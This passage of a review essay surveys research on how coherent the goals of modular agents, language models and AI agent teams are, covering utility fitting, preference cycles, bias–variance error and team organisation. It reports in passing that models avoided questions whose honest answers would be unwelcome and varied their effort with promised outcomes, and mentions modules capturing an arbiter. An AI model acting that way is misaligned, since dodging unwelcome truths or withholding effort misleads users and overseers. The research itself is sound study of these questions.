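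Developers can also train the whole system on one objective from the beginning, which is called end-to-end training. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* contrasts this with systems whose parts learn from different objectives. For example, one part may learn to predict the next sensory input while another learns to earn rewards. Or a high-level controller may set goals for a low-level one, which learns by trying to meet them. Because the low-level controller's goals serve the rest of the system, the two controllers don't have to compete.

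Recent work suggests that modules can be useful without having rival goals. *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, from January 2026, describes an agent that learns two maps, one centred on itself and one fixed to its surroundings, and uses both to reach a single goal. The goal and obstacles moved every 1,000 attempts. The agent with both maps quickly found good routes again, while an agent with only the fixed map took much longer. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* found that agents with less specialised modules estimated their situation less accurately and performed worse.

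*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) gives each robot in a group a separate learner for each feature of its surroundings that it senses. A fixed procedure called the council blends the learners' preferred actions into one. This works only if the designers choose actions that can be blended sensibly. If one learner prefers to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average may be to drive straight into it.

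Separate rewards have a clearer advantage when the importance of each need varies or isn't known in advance. When these weights change, a single learner has to learn new values, whereas an arbiter can reweight the values its modules have already learned. Those values may need some correction because the agent will now behave differently, but the modules don't have to relearn them from scratch.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing their simple sum with an arbiter that learns how much weight to give each need. If the modules could influence those weights, they would have a reason to capture the arbiter, as in Sotala's dilemma. The arbiter would also need its own reward to learn from. If that reward is one score for how well the agent is doing overall, the designers still have to decide how much thirst is as bad as a given amount of hunger.

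## Coherence measured in language models and teams of AI agents

The designer of a modular agent knows each module's goal because they chose its reward, but nobody specifies a language model's goals this way. Developers train the model to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and any preferences it has come from that training. Researchers have to estimate those preferences from the model's choices and then check whether they are consistent with each other.

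### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models pairs of these events, asked each model which event it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They gave each model most prompts ten times and also swapped the order of the two events.

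A model often gives different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore gave each event a bell-shaped range of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The chance that a model chooses event x over event y is then

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first event about 84% of the time. If the means are 2 and 0, it should do so about 98% of the time.

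The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The larger the model, the more accurate the predictions were and the rarer cycles became. In the largest models, choices among three events formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three events are cyclic.

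Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. The estimates therefore help predict answers to a different kind of question, though they miss many of them.

In another test, models chose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbola fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola fitted better in more capable models. In a person, this curve would predict changes of mind like the dieter's, but the experiment didn't test for them because every choice included an immediate payment. The models never received any money, and they may simply have reproduced a pattern from human writing.

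Mazeika and colleagues also found that probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, could predict the model's utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. A model can adopt personas with very different preferences, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a pattern of activity that follows the model's preferences as prompts change them. One mechanism for valuing options may therefore serve different goals at different times, so finding such a mechanism would not show that the model has one lasting goal. Kable and Glimcher's single valuing system could similarly serve a person's rival interests.

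### Whether the ranking survives other ways of asking

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. The order of the options mattered more. When a model had no clear favourite, it often chose the same letter whichever event was listed first. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B.

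The researchers interpret this habit as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. If a model always answers A, each event wins half the time across the two orders. Treating such pairs as ties made the predictions more accurate, which is good evidence that the habit appears mainly where preferences are weak. But a user normally asks a question once, in only one order, so the answer may depend on that order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring that an option's utility not depend on its label.

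Letting a model answer only A or B also makes its preferences look complete, because it cannot decline to choose. This affects the *Utility Engineering* finding that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

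GPT-4o may have learned to give the neutral answer that all lives matter equally, since developers train models to treat people equally. It might still favor some nationalities when it has to choose. But the forced choices alone can't establish that it has a firm ranking of nationalities.

Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Such an answer could mean that the model is indifferent or that its preferences have a gap. Slightly improving one of the options could help researchers tell which.

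Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the possible answers in reverse order, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its wording. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the populations of 15 countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone using such a survey to decide which country a model most resembles could therefore get a different result by reversing the order of the answers.

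A more demanding test changes the options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders", each with seven statements in which one valuable feature becomes stronger at every step. A ladder might, for example, begin with a country that lets people criticise the government in private and end with one that fully protects criticism in public. If a model prefers the fourth step to some unrelated statement, it should also prefer the fifth step to that statement. If it instead prefers the unrelated statement to the fifth step, but also prefers the fifth step to the fourth, its preferences form a cycle.

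The researchers compared each step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passed if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as the steps improved. The average pass rate across 16 model versions was only 59.5%, although the models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97% of the time. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

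| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest version did worse than the middle one. Small models often learn partly from the answers of larger ones, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. In another model, GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

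The pass rate is strict, because a single small dip over seven steps counts as a failure even if the model's choices mostly move in the right direction. They usually did, since a statement's position on its ladder helped to predict new choices for about 95% of ladders. The pass rate is also lenient, because a model passes if it ignores the improvements and always picks the unrelated statement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step. The ladder results are strong evidence against near-perfect coherence, but a utility function could still predict most of a model's choices.

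Models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on the value of lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learn from. If so, a model could have cyclic preferences because, like Bales's board, it combines the views of people who rank the options differently. The ladder test can't confirm this, since a single inconsistent source could produce the same pattern.

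Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what someone else wants. If a shopper would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, they should accept the pen plus $7 in exchange for the mug. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates were consistent in this way and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. This matters for software that uses such estimates to act for a person, but is only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences.

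### Whether models act on their preferences

Most of these studies use questions about events that won't happen. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models instead had to act on their choices. In one experiment, each model answered one question from each of 900 pairs. In another, it chose one professional task from each of 720 pairs and started work on it.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. But some of the weaker models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation without them was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

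Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if coherence is a property of behaviour. But a model can stop favouring whichever option comes first without its values becoming more orderly, so the smaller correlations are the better guide to whether more capable models have more orderly values.

The experiments also found preferences that developers probably didn't intend. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These patterns were consistent enough to predict the models' choices, but they could reflect several separate habits rather than one overall goal.

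A goal should also affect how hard an agent works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

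Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been promised. Across 8,400 pairs, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. The models doing the work could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of the time when they were told to make a strong effort. The promised outcome did affect their work somewhat, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated cause.

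This is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes doesn't automatically become a motive. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but that explanation is less convincing because harmful causes did have an effect. That effect may come from training models not to help with harmful projects, which could work without the models comparing utilities.

Models' preferences predict some of their other behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that these preferences matched the advice models gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A utility function estimated from one kind of choice therefore needs testing on other kinds before anyone treats it as the goal behind a model's behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way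 to make such comparisons by estimating preferences from economic choice tests and game play and expressing both in the same terms.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Instead of asking what models prefer, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how they fail. A model that attempts the same task many times may make the same mistake each time or a different one on every attempt. The researchers divide the error accordingly:

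Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose an agent writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance between the score and 1.

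| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test like this, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If an agent's pass rate improves from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%, although its results vary exactly as much as before. Error-incoherence can therefore rise because a model's consistent mistakes have fallen faster than its random ones, even if the model has not become more erratic.

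Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, real software problems and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the science questions, they used a measure based on the probabilities a model gave to each answer. Other versions of the measure gave similar results.

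Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer and took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, but about equally accurate. Question difficulty and pass rates therefore don't easily explain the difference.

Long reasoning may still be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause, since a confused model may write more before it answers. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives models more chances to go back and correct mistakes.

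The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. On a general knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and lower variance. On easy questions variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions bias fell faster, so error-incoherence tended to rise, although that trend was noisy.

The researchers found a clearer trend in small networks trained to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks again reduced bias faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to take a long series of accurate steps towards it.

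Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. If a single answer has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 80%. Averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 20%. Experiments with o4-mini on science questions confirmed the pattern. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo them and start again.

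Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks where training rewards roughly what developers want. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve.

Neither bias nor variance shows whether a system has a goal. An archer with a shaky hand has a clear goal but high variance, while a clock that is always five minutes slow is biased without having any goal. Variance can also come from a conflict between goals. If a model adopted one persona in half its attempts and another in the rest, each attempt could be purposeful, but the measure would count the difference between the personas as variance. To tell switching from noise, researchers would have to check whether the attempts fall into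 distinct groups and whether the choices within each group are consistent with each other.

### How an orderly ranking can go with erratic behaviour

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models are more coherent, while *The Hot Mess of AI* found that they are sometimes less coherent. Both results can be right because the first paper tested one-letter answers about what a model prefers, and the second tested a model's attempts to reach a correct result, often through a long series of steps.

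Small inconsistencies matter much more over a long series of choices. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of making the right choice at each step and can't recover from a mistake. If we tested its choices one at a time, it would look almost perfectly consistent, but it would complete a 20-step task 67% of the time and a 100-step task only 13% of the time.

The studies also treat random variation in opposite ways. Mazeika and colleagues combine repeated answers, with the options presented in both orders, before they look for a ranking. This removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. For example, a model that chooses one event over another 70% of the time can have perfectly consistent average preferences and still contradict them in 30% of its answers to that question.

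The two studies agree that larger models are more consistent on easy questions. They differ over long and difficult tasks, which the forced choices don't cover. An agent's variation from one attempt to another is more relevant for predicting what it will do over a day's work, while the fitted utilities are more useful for predicting what many copies of a model will prefer on average.

### Debate within one model

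Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found that these steps often resemble a discussion between people with different personalities and expertise. Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, showed more varied perspectives than ordinary models, and more conflict between the internal features associated with those perspectives.

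The researchers then tested whether this helps. When they rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to use more conversational behaviour. In another experiment, models first trained on dialogues improved at reasoning considerably faster than models first trained on monologues. This is good evidence that a conversational style helps a model learn to reason, but it doesn't show that more disagreement would make any particular answer more accurate.

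The debate also doesn't show that the model contains subagents. One network generates all the voices, and training rewards them together for the same correct answer. A voice that says "wait, that can't be right" may exist only to find a mistake. It would look more like a subagent if it lost the argument and then tried to get the same result another way, such as by repeating its proposal under a different description.

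These voices are closer to the several ways of thinking that Ngo recommends than to the dieter's rival interests, because they can disagree about how to solve a problem while aiming for the same result. They also may not be the parts in Lee and colleagues' pooling theorems, which could describe the model's output mathematically even if no such voices existed.

### Teams with and without a leader

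A team of AI agents has more obvious parts, because each agent has its own instructions and record of what it has done. In a centralised team, one agent divides up the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents choose tasks and share information among themselves.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: centralised, decentralised, a hybrid of the two, and one whose members work independently. The researchers tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and designs across three model families and six sets of tasks. They gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing resources, so that differences in results would reflect how the agents were organised.

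Using a team helped less when a single agent was already good at a task. Teams also seemed to lose efficiency on tasks that require many tools. Mistakes tended to spread further in teams without central checking, which is a practical reason to have a leader even when all the agents have the same goal.

Central control of a team of agents can remove many small errors, but it adds a single point of failure. Suppose ten agents each complete one part of a project, each part is right 95% of the time, and the project fails if any part is wrong. The project then succeeds 60% of the time. If a lead agent finds and fixes 80% of the mistakes, each part is right 99% of the time and the project succeeds 90% of the time. But if the lead agent also misunderstands the whole assignment 5% of the time, the success rate falls to 86%.

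*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats centralised and decentralised teams as the two ends of a range. A designer can vary the size of each piece of work the team delegates and how the team routes it. Intermediate designs worked best for some tasks, while designs at or near one end worked best for others. This is evidence against a general rule that a group of agents needs a central controller to act effectively.

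Commercial tools already mix the two approaches. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent delegates work to teammates, which work in parallel on different parts of a project and coordinate with each other. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a workspace shared by people and agents. People set the strategy and Claude carries it out, so the overall goal comes from outside the group of agents.

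### What holds a team of agents together

A team may act as a unit because its members are copies of one model. Copies run the same trained network, so they are likely to have similar preferences and interpret instructions in similar ways. But different instructions or personas can lead them to pursue different goals. Each copy also has only the information it has seen or been given, so even two copies with the same preferences can edit the same file and undo each other's work.

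Different networks can also have similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79, though it was only about 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks. A team of models from several companies might therefore agree on much of its work without negotiating.

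Building a team from copies of the same model also has a drawback. Copies that check each other can catch random slips, since they are unlikely all to make the same one, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from their shared training. Like averaging answers, this checking makes the team more consistent but can leave shared mistakes in place.

A team can also stay coherent through dominance, in which members follow a leader's instructions even when they would have made different decisions on their own. This depends on the leader staying in charge and understanding the work. Agreed procedures, such as a shared list of tasks that agents claim one at a time, can prevent conflicts without a leader or similar preferences, but only while the agents follow them and the rules cover the problem that comes up.

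Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could replace half the copies with a different company's model, remove the leader halfway through a project, or take away the shared task list. If the team kept working towards the same result after losing its leader, its unity would have to come from something else. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* comes closest, since it varies the organisation while keeping the tools and prompts the same.

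However, success on a shared task is weak evidence about how competing goals become one. The agents in these experiments all work on a task someone else chose, so their main difficulty is coordination. A stronger test would give each agent a different private goal, as the dieter's parts have, and let the agents organise themselves. Researchers could then see whether the agents compromised, followed a leader or kept undoing each other's work, and whether any agreement lasted once one agent could gain by breaking it.
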